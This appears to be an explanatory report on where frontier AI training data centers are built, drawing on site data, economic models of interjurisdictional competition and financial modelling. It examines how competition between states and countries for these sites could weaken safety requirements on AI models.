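# Where frontier AI training sites are built, and how competition for them affects government oversight

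## Training sites, host governments and the terms they bargain over

Companies train the most capable AI models in very large data centers, and they have some choice about where to build them. American states and foreign countries compete for the investment with tax breaks, quick access to electricity and sometimes lighter regulation. Some of these governments are also working out how to supervise the models trained there. The competition could become a race to the bottom, in which each government fears losing a project to its neighbor and settles for weaker rules than all of them together would prefer. Whether that happens to AI safety rules depends first on which companies and governments bargain with each other, and over what terms.

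### What a training site is

Training is the computation in which a model learns from data, and frontier training compute is the computing capacity used to train the most capable models of the day. A training site is a data center, or a campus of them, that a company builds largely to train such models. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of these facilities from satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one AI data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), share a hardware owner or operator, and run specialized AI chips.

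Two units describe their size. Megawatts of IT power measure the electricity that the computing hardware can draw; cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50% on top. H100-equivalents measure computing power in multiples of the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. The four largest sites in November 2026 are all in the United States:

| Site | Owner | Users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
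| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 MW on average. The figures for AI sites are rough. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a power estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. The figures also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This pace affects bargaining because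 a developer that dislikes one government's terms will soon be choosing its next site.

None of this shows what the chips are used for. One site can run many jobs at once for several customers, and the same chips can train a model one month and answer users' questions the next. "Training site" therefore refers to a site's main purpose, which can change.

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the operator is the company that runs the data center. They are often different companies, since most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI. At Abilene, Crusoe is developing the campus, Epoch AI's data lists Oracle as the owner, and OpenAI uses the computing power. The host government is that of the state or country where the site stands, and the home government is that of the country where the developer has its headquarters. For Abilene, the host is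 Texas and the home is the United States. For Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 owns and OpenAI is to use, the host is the United Arab Emirates and the home is the United States. When the operator signs for land and power, the host government may be negotiating with a company that has no say in how models are trained or tested.

### Why training can move, and what ties it down

Distance can matter for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, because someone is waiting for the answer. During training, no user is waiting. The chips have to be close to one another, at least with current technology, but the cluster can be far from the model's users. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) interviewed ten specialists from policy, research and the large cloud companies for *Compute North vs. Compute South*. The interviewees said that developers could usually send training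 work to American data centers without a significant loss of performance, whereas voice assistants, for example, get worse when the server is far away.

Sources disagree about how much distance matters for serving models. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York and about 50 milliseconds to travel the 10,000 km to Tokyo, while a model takes some ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. The Washington think tank Brookings, in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), still treats serving as sensitive to delay. Epoch AI's arithmetic is convincing for written answers, but it does not settle the question for speech, vehicles and games. Both sources agree that distance constrains training less than serving.

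Even without users to serve, a training site needs electricity. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but around 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. That total is for all American AI data centers, however, and a country that could not supply 30 gigawatts can still supply one or two. Many more governments can therefore bid for the next site than could host the whole industry. Developers also care about time to power, which is the time from a project's approval until its first chips run. Brookings reports that a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States, though the country remains among the fastest in the world.

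Chips are the second constraint, because a foreign host needs hardware that the American government lets companies export. Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed the cloud regions of six large providers in October 2023 and found the H100 in the United States and the Netherlands but not in China, to which Washington had barred its export. The need for capital further limits which countries can host training sites. Abilene alone needs about $32 billion for construction and equipment, and Gulf states have used sovereign wealth to enter the business.

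Security and law also affect where developers train models. A training site holds the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Such sites are also hard to hide or defend. On March 1, 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East. A host's courts and agencies may be able to compel a company to disclose data, which deters developers. However, some European organizations need to train in Europe because they hold data that cannot leave it.

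### Where the computing is now

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page put 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, with less than a fifth in all other countries. This is the latest estimate by country, and it is based on customs records and data on domestic chip production. An older count of large chip clusters, which Epoch AI dates to May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. The methods differ, so the two estimates do not show that China's share fell, and smuggling makes both Chinese figures uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

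Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting machines in all countries, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

These shares cover AI computing in general, and Epoch AI believes that frontier developers don't hold most of it. A machine's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since customers can rent it remotely, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Counts of buildings are even less useful. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, lists 5,427 American data centers in its 2026 AI Index, but that count includes ordinary server halls.

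The list of the largest sites is better evidence for frontier training, though it is incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page estimated in September 2026 that the sites it tracked held 44% of global AI computing power. Of these sites, 14 are in Texas, 7 in Ohio and 7 in Virginia. The largest site outside the United States, in Johor, Malaysia, ranks fifth by power at 473 MW. On this evidence, the competition for frontier sites is now mostly between American states. That may change, as Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Stargate UAE would have about 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, nearly twice what Colossus 2 has now.

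### What each side brings to the bargain

Governments can offer tax exemptions, land, power and fast permits. Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's philanthropic arm, describes foreign governments trying to attract developers with abundant energy, streamlined permitting and large subsidies.

How much a government can ask in return depends on its location advantage, which is how much more its site is worth to the developer than the next-best alternative. Suppose a Texas site is worth $1 billion more to a developer than its best option elsewhere. Texas can then attach conditions that cost the developer up to $1 billion before leaving becomes the better choice. Once the site is built, the host gains leverage because moving is so expensive, and Brookings worries that foreign hosts could use that leverage in a diplomatic dispute. A developer that foresees this will want its terms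 in writing early.

The conditions can cover jobs, payment for grid upgrades, water use and physical security, as well as reporting on large training runs, inspection, or testing of the model. Local politics is mostly about the building. Brookings lists complaints about electricity and water consumption, the small number of permanent jobs, local power prices and land use. Some American counties already have moratoriums on new data centers, several state legislatures are considering statewide ones, and some governors are turning to taxes on data centers' energy use. A safety requirement here means a legal duty meant to reduce harm from the model itself, such as testing, audit, incident reporting or protection of the weights. A county that stops construction to protect its aquifer, or a state that waives its sales tax on servers, leaves these duties unchanged.

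Rules about the site are easy to tell apart from rules about the model in most cases. An air-pollution permit for gas turbines is about the site, since it would be the same if the servers streamed films, while a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities is about the model. Security is harder to classify because guards and network defenses protect both the building and the model's weights, and a host government may demand them for either reason.

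Rules also differ in what brings a company under them, and this decides whether moving the site gets the developer out.

A site-bound rule applies because the computing takes place on a government's territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues report that Norway, for instance, requires data center operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. That requirement would not apply to a data center built in Sweden.

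A developer-bound rule applies because of who the developer is or where it does business, regardless of where it trains its models. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 takes this approach to evidence. It lets American law enforcement use a warrant to obtain data from an American company even if the data center is abroad. A home government could similarly require its developers to test models they train abroad.

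A market-bound rule applies because a company offers its model to users in a territory. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe, even if they trained the models entirely in Texas.

Competition for sites therefore most directly threatens rules that depend on where a model is trained. It can weaken rules that depend on where a developer is headquartered or sells its products only if a government softens them to please the developer, or if the developer is willing to move its headquarters or give up a market as well.

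### Compute governance and its tie to location

Compute governance is the oversight of AI through the chips and data centers it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for it. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and hard to trace, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and owners can stop others from using. A large cluster of chips can also be detected from its power use and cooling. Very few firms make advanced chips, which gives governments a small number of places to intervene.

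Some of the instruments they discuss are for gathering information, including reports from cloud companies and developers on large training runs, an international registry of chips, and monitoring of workloads in ways that protect customers' privacy. Others are for enforcement, including physical limits on how many chips can work together, remote controls in the hardware, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky run begins. They offer these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

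*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the operator a role like a bank's under money-laundering law. The operator would secure the models on its machines, keep records, check who its customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. It can probably use billing and basic technical data to tell a training run from serving and to estimate how much computing the run used. But it cannot tell what data went into the model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. This seriously limits what a host government can learn from the site. The government can use the operator for reporting and customer checks, but it needs the developer for model testing.

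Every state, however small, has authority over things on its own soil, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues call this the most enforceable kind of jurisdiction. A host government could require an audit before a training run starts. A government that tries to regulate a data center abroad may struggle to enforce its orders and face objections from the host state. A host's power is limited, however, because developers can move their computing elsewhere. Heim and colleagues say that many countries would need to adopt their scheme to keep AI work from migrating to places with less oversight.

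Yet several of these instruments depend less on location than the argument implies. Heim and colleagues place duties on the company that owns and operates the data center more than on the site itself, so an American operator could still be bound by American duties in Malaysia. A chip registry can track chips wherever they are moved. Location is essential for physical inspection, and for governments with no other leverage over the developer. The United States has the developers' headquarters and the European Union has a market they want, but a small host country may have only the site, so it stands to lose the most oversight if competition forces it to drop its conditions.

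### Three losses to keep apart

Competition for sites can also waste money and time. Value that disappears this way is called an efficiency loss, and it takes three forms that are easy to confuse.

A developer may build where power costs more or arrives later because a subsidy or a lighter rule makes up the difference to the company. The extra cost or delay is still a loss overall.

A government may also pay a developer to build where it would have built anyway. Most of the money then simply moves from taxpayers to shareholders, and the site is no worse. The waste lies in the damage done by raising that money through other taxes, or in the loss of public services it would otherwise have bought.

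The remaining loss comes from safety requirements. A test that delays a training run by a month causes a net loss only if the harm it prevents is smaller than the loss from the delay. Much of that harm would fall on people outside the host's territory, so a host that counts only its own residents will undervalue the test. If the developer moves to avoid the test, it bears the extra cost of the new site instead of the loss from the delay, so adding the two would be double-counting.

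## Economic models of governments competing for a site

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition between governments improves policy or weakens it. Most of their models concern schools, taxes or factory pollution, but they are still useful for studying AI training sites because each one specifies the conditions under which a government will keep a worthwhile rule that could drive away investment.

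### When competition produces good rules

Governments cannot easily find out what people would pay for a public service, because people who expect to be taxed for it have a reason to understate how much they want it. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that people show what they want by moving. A family with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. If there are enough towns, residents end up with roughly the services they are willing to pay for, much as shoppers do with goods.

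Tiebout's model has seven assumptions. Residents can move freely, know what every town offers, have many towns to choose from, and live on dividends, so jobs don't limit where they live. One town's services neither help nor harm people in another. Every town has an ideal size because some resource is fixed, such as a beach with room for 13,000 residents. Towns below that size try to attract people, and towns above it try to shrink. The assumption that services don't affect other towns matters most for AI safety rules, and Tiebout relaxed it later in the article. A town benefits when its neighbor sprays trees against Dutch elm disease, for example, and suffers when its neighbor's policing is poor. Where such effects are large, he wrote, "some form of integration may be indicated."

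Tiebout wrote about households, but later economists extended his model to firms. *Theories of Tax Competition* (Wilson, 1999) describes a version in which each firm pays a tax equal to the cost of the public services it uses, and the outcome is again efficient. In *A Critique of Tiebout's Theory of Local Public Expenditures* (1981), Bewley doubted that Tiebout's model amounts to a general theory. He built a rigorous version in which competition does lead to an efficient outcome, and found that its assumptions make local public goods essentially private. When he relaxed those assumptions in a series of examples, some had no stable outcome, and in others a different outcome would have made some people better off and nobody worse off.

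Oates and Schwab, in *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (1988), added regulation, which brings the theory closer to safety requirements. In their model, local governments set a tax or subsidy on capital and a standard for environmental quality, and they want capital because it raises local wages. If the residents are all workers with the same interests and decide by majority vote, competition does no harm. They leave capital untaxed and tighten the standard until a further improvement would cost as much as they would pay for it. They choose well because the people who would earn more under a laxer standard would also breathe the dirtier air.

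The result fails when residents have different interests or when the government taxes capital. If it taxes capital, each new factory brings revenue as well as wages, so the government has an extra reason to loosen the standard. A county that collects property tax on servers would have this incentive.

### When competition produces weak ones

Zodrow and Mieszkowski (1986), in *Pigou, Tiebout, Property Taxation, and the Underprovision of Local Public Goods*, worked out what happens when governments depend on taxing capital. Their country consists of identical small jurisdictions, each with a fixed amount of land. Capital can move anywhere, but the national total is fixed. Each government pays for services with a tax on local capital and a flat tax per resident, and the model caps the flat tax below what the government would choose. Each government expects a higher capital tax to drive some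 capital away, so it adds services only up to the point where

value to residents of the last dollar of services = 1 / (1 − Tφ/K).

Here T is the tax per unit of capital, K is the local stock of capital, and φ is the capital the government expects to lose for each unit it adds to the tax. Suppose Tφ/K is 0.2, so that a 1% rise in the tax would drive out 0.2% of the capital. The last dollar spent on services must then be worth $1.25 to residents, so the government turns down a program worth $1.10 per dollar.

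Yet no capital leaves. All the governments set the same tax, so owners of capital cannot do better elsewhere and earn less. Each government keeps its tax low for fear of a loss that would not occur if they all raised taxes together. Wilson describes the same effect as an external benefit, because a region that raises its tax sends capital and tax revenue to other regions, a gain its government ignores. He adds that economists have applied the idea to competition through weaker environmental standards. Zodrow and Mieszkowski assume that services have no effects across borders, so in their model fear for the tax base is enough to cause the shortfall in services. An AI safety rule would face that problem and would also have effects across borders.

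A training site goes to one place or another, unlike capital that can move in small amounts. *Noncooperative Equilibria in Regional Environmental Policies When Plant Locations are Endogenous* (Markusen, Morey and Olewiler, 1995) models a choice of this kind. One firm sells in two regions and can build a plant in each, supply both from a single plant, or shut down. Using a single plant saves money but adds the cost of shipping between the regions. Production pollutes the region that hosts it, and each region sets its own pollution tax or standard, taking the other's as given. If residents dislike the pollution only moderately, the regions usually undercut each other to get the plant. If residents dislike it enough, each region wants the plant in the other one, and both are likely to raise their taxes until the firm shuts down.

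Competition for a training site could make local rules too strict for some harms and too weak for others. Noise and water use stay near the building, so a county may regulate them too strictly and push out a project that was worth having overall. Harm from the trained model can occur anywhere, and a county that rejects the building doesn't escape that risk, because the developer can train the same model in another state.

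### Bidding with subsidies

Governments can also pay firms to come. Black and Hoyt argued in 1989 that such bidding can be socially efficient if firms know how productive they would be in each place. Slattery (2023), in *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, builds on their approach. In Slattery's model, a firm adds each state's subsidy offer to the profit it expects there and chooses the state with the highest total. The firm tells states when a rival is ahead, so they can raise their offers. The runner-up drops out once it has offered everything the firm is worth to it, and the winner only has to match the runner-up's total of subsidy and expected profit. When Volkswagen chose Chattanooga in 2008, for example, Tennessee gave it over $550 million, and Alabama had offered at least $400 million.

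Slattery illustrates the model with a firm that would earn $50 million in one state and $40 million in another. Hosting the firm is worth $80 million to the first state and $100 million to the second. Without subsidies, the firm goes to the first state, and the combined gain is $130 million. With subsidies, the first state bids its full $80 million, and the second wins by paying about $90 million. The combined gain rises to $140 million, but the winning state keeps only about $10 million, and the firm gets the rest.

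Estimates for real American subsidies are consistent with this. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, finds that competition raises welfare by less than 5% compared with a ban on subsidies, and that firms capture all of the gains. The 2023 version of the model defines welfare as the firm's profit plus the value to the host state, so it excludes risks to anyone else.

A developer with several campuses may do even better. In a model by Lapointe and Morand, a firm that can split its investment between plants invests more, makes the plants more different from one another, and collects larger subsidies, though the result can still be best for society. Regulation can also become part of the bargaining. Slattery points out that trade associations may use other states' rules as leverage when they lobby for changes in their own state.

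### A two-state example

Suppose a training site is worth 100 to a developer if built in state A and 90 if built in state B, which gives A a location advantage of 10. Hosting the site is worth 20 to either state. A site-bound safety requirement, such as an outside audit of each large training run, would cost the developer 15. The resulting reduction in risk would be worth 60 to the world as a whole, including only 3 to the host state. These figures are invented and are in millions of dollars.

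The first case has no subsidies. If only A adopts the requirement, the site is worth 85 to the developer in A and 90 in B, so the developer builds in B. A loses 20 and B gains 20. Nobody is safer, and the developer is worse off by 10 because B is a worse location. If both states adopt the requirement, the site is worth 85 in A and 75 in B, so the developer stays in A. The world gains 60 at a cost of 15, for a net gain of 45.

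A can still impose a requirement alone if it costs the developer less than the location advantage of 10. The developer pays the whole cost, so A will adopt a requirement costing 9 even though it receives only 3 of the benefit.

When both states bid, B will offer up to 20, which would give the developer 110. A has to match that, so it pays a subsidy of 10 and keeps 10 of the 20 it gains from hosting. If A adds a requirement, its site becomes less attractive, and A has to make up the entire difference in cash. A requirement costing 9 raises the subsidy from 10 to 19, and A gets only 3 in return. A therefore drops a rule that it would have kept if the states were not bidding. If the requirement costs c, A ends up with 20 + 3 − (10 + c), or 13 − c, compared with 10 without it, so A adopts the requirement only if c is less than 3.

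The requirement costing 15 has no chance. With it in place the site is worth 23 to A, and if A bid all of that, the developer would get 108 in A and could still get 110 in B. These are the results for that requirement in each case:

| Case | Site goes to | Developer gets | Host state gets | Everyone else gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies, no requirement | A | 100 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
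| No subsidies, A alone has it | B | 90 | 20 | 0 | 110 |
| No subsidies, both have it | A | 85 | 23 | 57 | 165 |
| Bidding, no requirement | A | 110 | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Bidding, A alone has it | B | 108 | 2 | 0 | 110 |
| Bidding, both have it | A | 98 | 10 | 57 | 165 |

The last row suggests that the states may not agree on a common rule, because A gains nothing from it. Hosting under the requirement is worth 23 to either state, so B bids up to 23, and A has to pay 13 to win. A keeps 10, the same as with no requirement. The common rule is still worth 45 to the world, but competition passes even the local benefit to the developer. If the two states also agreed to stop paying subsidies, A would keep 23.

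### What the result depends on

A rejects the requirement while bidding mainly because most of the benefit falls outside the state. If all 60 of the benefit fell in A, it would adopt the requirement even while bidding, since it would pay 15 more in subsidy and get 60 back. This is close to what Oates and Schwab found. Bidding makes A count the developer's costs in full, as an efficient government should. But A counts only a twentieth of the benefit, so it will adopt a requirement only if the total benefit is more than twenty times the cost. The share could easily be smaller. No American state has even 1% of the world's population, so if the harm from a model spread evenly across people, the host would bear less than 1% of it. Spillovers are the main theoretical reason to expect competition to weaken rules about models more than rules about noise or water.

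The developer's mobility matters too. Suppose the site were worth only 60 in B. B's best offer would then be 80, and A could impose the requirement, pay no subsidy, and still win with 85. A can do this only if its location advantage exceeds the value of hosting to B, and its requirements can cost at most the difference. (If A could tax the developer by that amount instead, each requirement would again cost A money.) A's freedom to impose requirements therefore depends on how large location advantages are in practice, which is a question for financial models of data centers. A developer-bound rule avoids the problem, because the developer owes the 15 in both states.

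More bidders make things harder for A, but the effect depends on whether states offer subsidies. Suppose a third state, C, enters, where the site is worth 98. Without subsidies, A can impose only requirements that cost less than 2. With subsidies, A has to pay 18 and keeps 2, but the limit on the cost of its requirements is still 3. Once states are bidding, an extra bidder mainly moves money to the developer. C does more damage to an agreement between A and B, because the developer can avoid their common requirement by choosing C at little cost. States may bid less aggressively if they benefit from a site next door. Slattery mentions Kim's extension of the auction model, in which a state captures some of the value when the firm picks its neighbor.

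The analysis so far covers a single site, but developers keep building new ones. States that expect to compete again can punish a neighbor for breaking an agreement, but the punishment may be weak. Suppose A and B have agreed to keep the requirement and pay no subsidies, and they take turns being the better location. If B drops the requirement when it is A's turn, B gains an extra 20. If A responds by dropping the requirement for good, B loses 3 in local safety on each later site it hosts. Even if B does not discount the future, it would have to expect to host at least seven later sites to do better by keeping the agreement.

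An agreement only to stop subsidies should be easier to sustain than the one on safety. B could take A's site by paying a little over 10, for a gain of almost 10, but it would then have to pay about 10 for each of its own later sites. Two future sites are enough to make cheating a net loss. However, Slattery reports that people often propose subsidy truces between states and that these rarely come about. If states cannot reach the easier agreement, the one on safety looks doubtful.

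Repeated dealings also limit the leverage a host gains once the site is built. State A could add the requirement then, but it has a reason not to if it also wants the next site.

### What competition prevents

The requirement in the example is worth four times its cost, but many rules are not. Suppose A considers a filing rule that costs the developer 9 and reduces local risks worth 1. Without bidding, A adopts the rule because the developer pays, and the world loses 8. When A has to win the site with subsidies, it bears the cost of 9 itself and drops the rule, however well meant. Competition therefore stops a host from imposing forms, duplicate audits and slow approvals at someone else's expense, as it can when it has a large location advantage and no need to bid.

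Tiebout also argued that because the taxes of neighboring towns are on the public record, voters can compare them, and a city manager whose costs are too high will soon lose the job. *The Market for Local Public Goods* (Banzhaf 2014) defends competition between jurisdictions for environmental goods, provided the goods are local. Wilson's survey starts with wasteful competition but ends with models in which competition helps. In one, governments do not always act in their residents' interests, but they behave better when capital and workers can leave.

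This is a good argument, and it applies to some AI rules. But a bidding state drops both the filing rule and the audit requirement because each costs more than its local benefit, regardless of how much good the rule does overall. A national government would count benefits across the whole country, so it would keep more of the good rules. However, it would also face less pressure to drop the bad ones, and it would still have little reason to count benefits abroad.

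### How writers on AI use these arguments

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, apply this kind of reasoning to countries. They argue that governments and companies have to trade off the risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which companies take advantage of differences between countries' rules, against the risk of fragmentation, in which companies face a patchwork of separate regimes. They think countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules. But they expect conflicting interests and high stakes to work against wider harmonization and push countries toward isolation, while companies try to capture the rule-makers.

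A club of this sort resembles the agreement between A and B. As state C shows, it can keep developers only while no outsider has a site nearly as good. For now, the electricity, chips and capital that a frontier site needs limit the number of such outsiders. Lancieri and colleagues support their case with examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. These examples make the pattern plausible for AI, but they cannot be used to estimate how much safety regulation would be lost.

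Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, also say that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals. Their model suggests that subsidies, by making computing cheaper, could reduce safety even if the rules stay the same. In the model, competing developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance helps a developer win, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. When computing gets cheaper, identical developers end up less safe if θ is greater than α/β. Here α measures how quickly safety improves with the computing used for it, β measures the same for performance, and θ measures how much extra performance reduces safety. With α and β at 0.5 and θ at 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both performance and safety lowers its odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%.

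A sales-tax exemption on servers makes computing cheaper, so a host government that grants one could raise the risk even if it keeps all its safety rules. This conclusion depends heavily on θ, which Jensen and colleagues vary rather than measure. In their model, a very large subsidy to a single developer lowers the risk, because a developer with no serious rival can afford to spend on safety.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, writes about rivalry between nations for technological leadership. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that this belief makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers considerably, and if developing AI faster without those rules makes the country more secure. He rejects all three premises. The performance gap between American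 and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, which suggests to him that leads do not last. He thinks well-designed rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. He also expects faster development without safeguards to spread the means for cyberattacks and biological weapons to adversaries as well.

The first of these replies supports common rules better than unilateral ones, because if rivals catch up within months, a country that regulates alone will soon face the same dangers from models trained elsewhere. The second relies on research about environmental regulation, including a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. If AI safety requirements are similarly cheap to meet, competition for sites would threaten fewer of them, at least where governments are not also bidding with subsidies.

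National rivalry can also affect rules that competition for sites mostly does not. A national government that fears falling behind has a reason to relax rules that apply to developers wherever they train, because those rules slow its own companies. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. The measure, which Abiri notes did not become law, would have restricted the states' rules whether or not any developer could move.

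## Financial modeling of where a data center pays best

A host government's ability to set conditions on developers depends on how much its location offers them over the alternatives, but developers keep the figures behind their choices private. The best public substitute is *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. *The Compute Coalition* estimates what the same data center would be worth in ten countries, and how much of that value it would lose through delay, expensive electricity or higher taxes. It does not model an AI safety rule, but its results give a rough idea of how much a rule would have to cost a developer before it affected where the developer builds.

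### How the Carnegie model works

The data center in the model draws 100 MW and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips, the most common choice for large projects in 2026. A big technology company builds it on empty land and pays for it out of its own cash flow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of construction, chips, cooling, electricity, maintenance and staff, as well as taxes and the time needed to open, in ten countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Finland, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. They ran the model twice for each country, once with the owner waiting for a grid connection and once with it burning gas on site until the connection arrives, and averaged the results.

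The site earns money by renting out computing power, or saves its owner the same amount if the owner uses the chips itself. An hour on one chip costs $10 at first, and the price falls as newer chips come out. Customers use the chips 70% of the time, and the owner replaces them every four years. The site takes a year after opening to reach full capacity, and then brings in nearly $200 million a month.

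The model adds up twelve years of cash flows and a terminal value, which is what the business would be worth at the end of that time. The terminal value is eight times average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Future money is discounted by about 6% a year after inflation. The total for a US site is roughly $10 billion, and these changes would reduce it:

| Change to a 100 MW site in the United States | Loss ($ million) |
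|---|---|
| 18 months' delay | 877 |
| One year's delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six months' delay | 353 |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | 338 |
| Three months' delay | 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers pay 60% | 172 |
| Loss of the immediate federal tax deduction for equipment | 61 |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | 60 |

### Why delay costs so much

A delay postpones all of a site's earnings. At a discount rate of 6% a year, $10 billion that arrives a year late is worth about $566 million less today, which is close to the model's figure of $543 million. Other changes affect only some of the site's revenue or costs. Electricity, for example, costs less than 5% of a US site's revenue under the model's assumptions.

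Chips and other computing equipment make up about 70% of the capital cost in the data behind the model, and Bank of America puts the share at 80%. This equipment costs about the same everywhere, so no country can offer much of a discount on the largest expense. Land is only about 1% of the capital cost, and permit fees are smaller still. India has much lower construction and labor costs than the United States but ranks below it because projects there take longer.

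Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention two further reasons why delay is harmful, which are that capital may sit idle and that a developer whose computing arrives late may fall behind its rivals. The $543 million figure probably leaves out the second, because the financial model values computing at its rental price. A developer racing to release its next AI model could lose more than that.

However, whether time matters most depends on which changes one compares. The table compares a year's delay with a doubling of the power price, but prices in some countries differ by more than that. According to the same paper, industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States. Losses in the model are proportional to the increase in the power price, so British prices would reduce the value of a US site by roughly $880 million. The ten extra months that a British project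 needs would reduce it by only $450 million to $590 million. By this rough estimate, Britain would gain more from US electricity prices than from US construction speeds.

### How the countries rank

Phillips-Robins and colleagues measure time to power from when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of electricity. They estimate about 22 months for the UAE, 24 for the United States, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. Their estimates for most of the ten countries are between two and three years.

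The UAE ranks first for value, 3.5% ahead of the United States. Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth, and Germany is last. This baseline leaves out India's planned tax holiday and the war in the Gulf. If American projects took nine months less, the United States would move to first place, and if they took a year longer, it would drop to fifth. India would rise to second if its projects took a year less.

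A loss of $543 million is enough to put the United States behind Finland, Canada and India, so its location advantage over each of them must be smaller than that, or under about 5.5% of the site's value.

The paper attributes the UAE's lead largely to speed, but building two months sooner adds only $90 million to $120 million in the model, about a third of the lead at most. The rest must come from something else, perhaps taxes, so faster construction alone may not be enough for another country to match the UAE.

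### What a safety requirement costs in months

The model makes it possible to express the cost of any requirement as a delay. Each month costs about $45 million if one divides the figure for a full year by twelve, and about $59 million if one uses the figures for three or six months. (The rates differ partly because the model discounts by whole years, which makes its results for short delays uneven.) The requirements below are invented:

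| Requirement | Direct cost | Equivalent delay, 100 MW site | Equivalent delay, 1 GW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outside audit | $5 million | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Monitoring for twelve years | $10 million a year, or $84 million in today's money | 6 to 8 weeks | 4 to 6 days |
| Six-month security review during construction | Staff time | None | None |
| Six-month security review before construction | Staff time | 6 months | 6 months |

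The last column is a rough estimate. It multiplies the cost of a month's delay by ten, assuming that a site ten times larger is worth ten times as much, and keeps the cost of the audit and monitoring the same, since auditing a model shouldn't cost more in a bigger building. At frontier scale, the direct cost of requiring audits and monitoring becomes small relative to the value of the site, while a rule that stops construction becomes far more expensive. A six-month halt would cost about $3.5 billion at 1 GW.

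The UAE would still rank first with either the audit or the monitoring, since it leads by about $350 million per 100 MW. The monitoring would move the United States from second to third only if the next country is within 0.8% of it. A review that delayed American construction by a year would drop the United States to fifth.

The same review can cost almost nothing or hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on when it happens. An operator can register the site, submit a security plan and set up checks on its customers while contractors build the data center. If the operator finishes all this before the power arrives, it causes no delay. If construction has to wait six months for the government to approve the security plan, the owner of a 100 MW site loses $353 million.

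Companies already handle ordinary permits this way. One operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers seek permits at several sites at once while they continue planning, and that finding energy delays projects more than permitting does. At New Carlisle, Indiana, construction and air-quality permitting happened at the same time, and nearly 500 MW was running within eighteen months. Texas's environmental agency approved Abilene's gas turbines eleven days after the application.

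Developers test a trained model after the chips are running, so a testing rule doesn't have to affect time to power. It could still delay a training run or a release. The site loses little if the developer uses the chips for other work in the meantime, but if they stand idle, a 100 MW site at full capacity loses up to $200 million of revenue a month. That is three or four times the cost of a month's delay in construction, because the owner has already paid for chips that are losing value.

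Fast approval also gives a government bargaining power. A state that can get a site running six months before its rivals offers a developer $353 million in value, slightly more than the $338 million from a typical package of state tax incentives. If no state pays subsidies, the faster state could attach requirements costing the developer nearly $353 million and still be its best choice. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly argue that governments able to shorten approvals will have considerable freedom over the terms they set. If rival states offer subsidies, much of this freedom disappears, as in the earlier two-state example.

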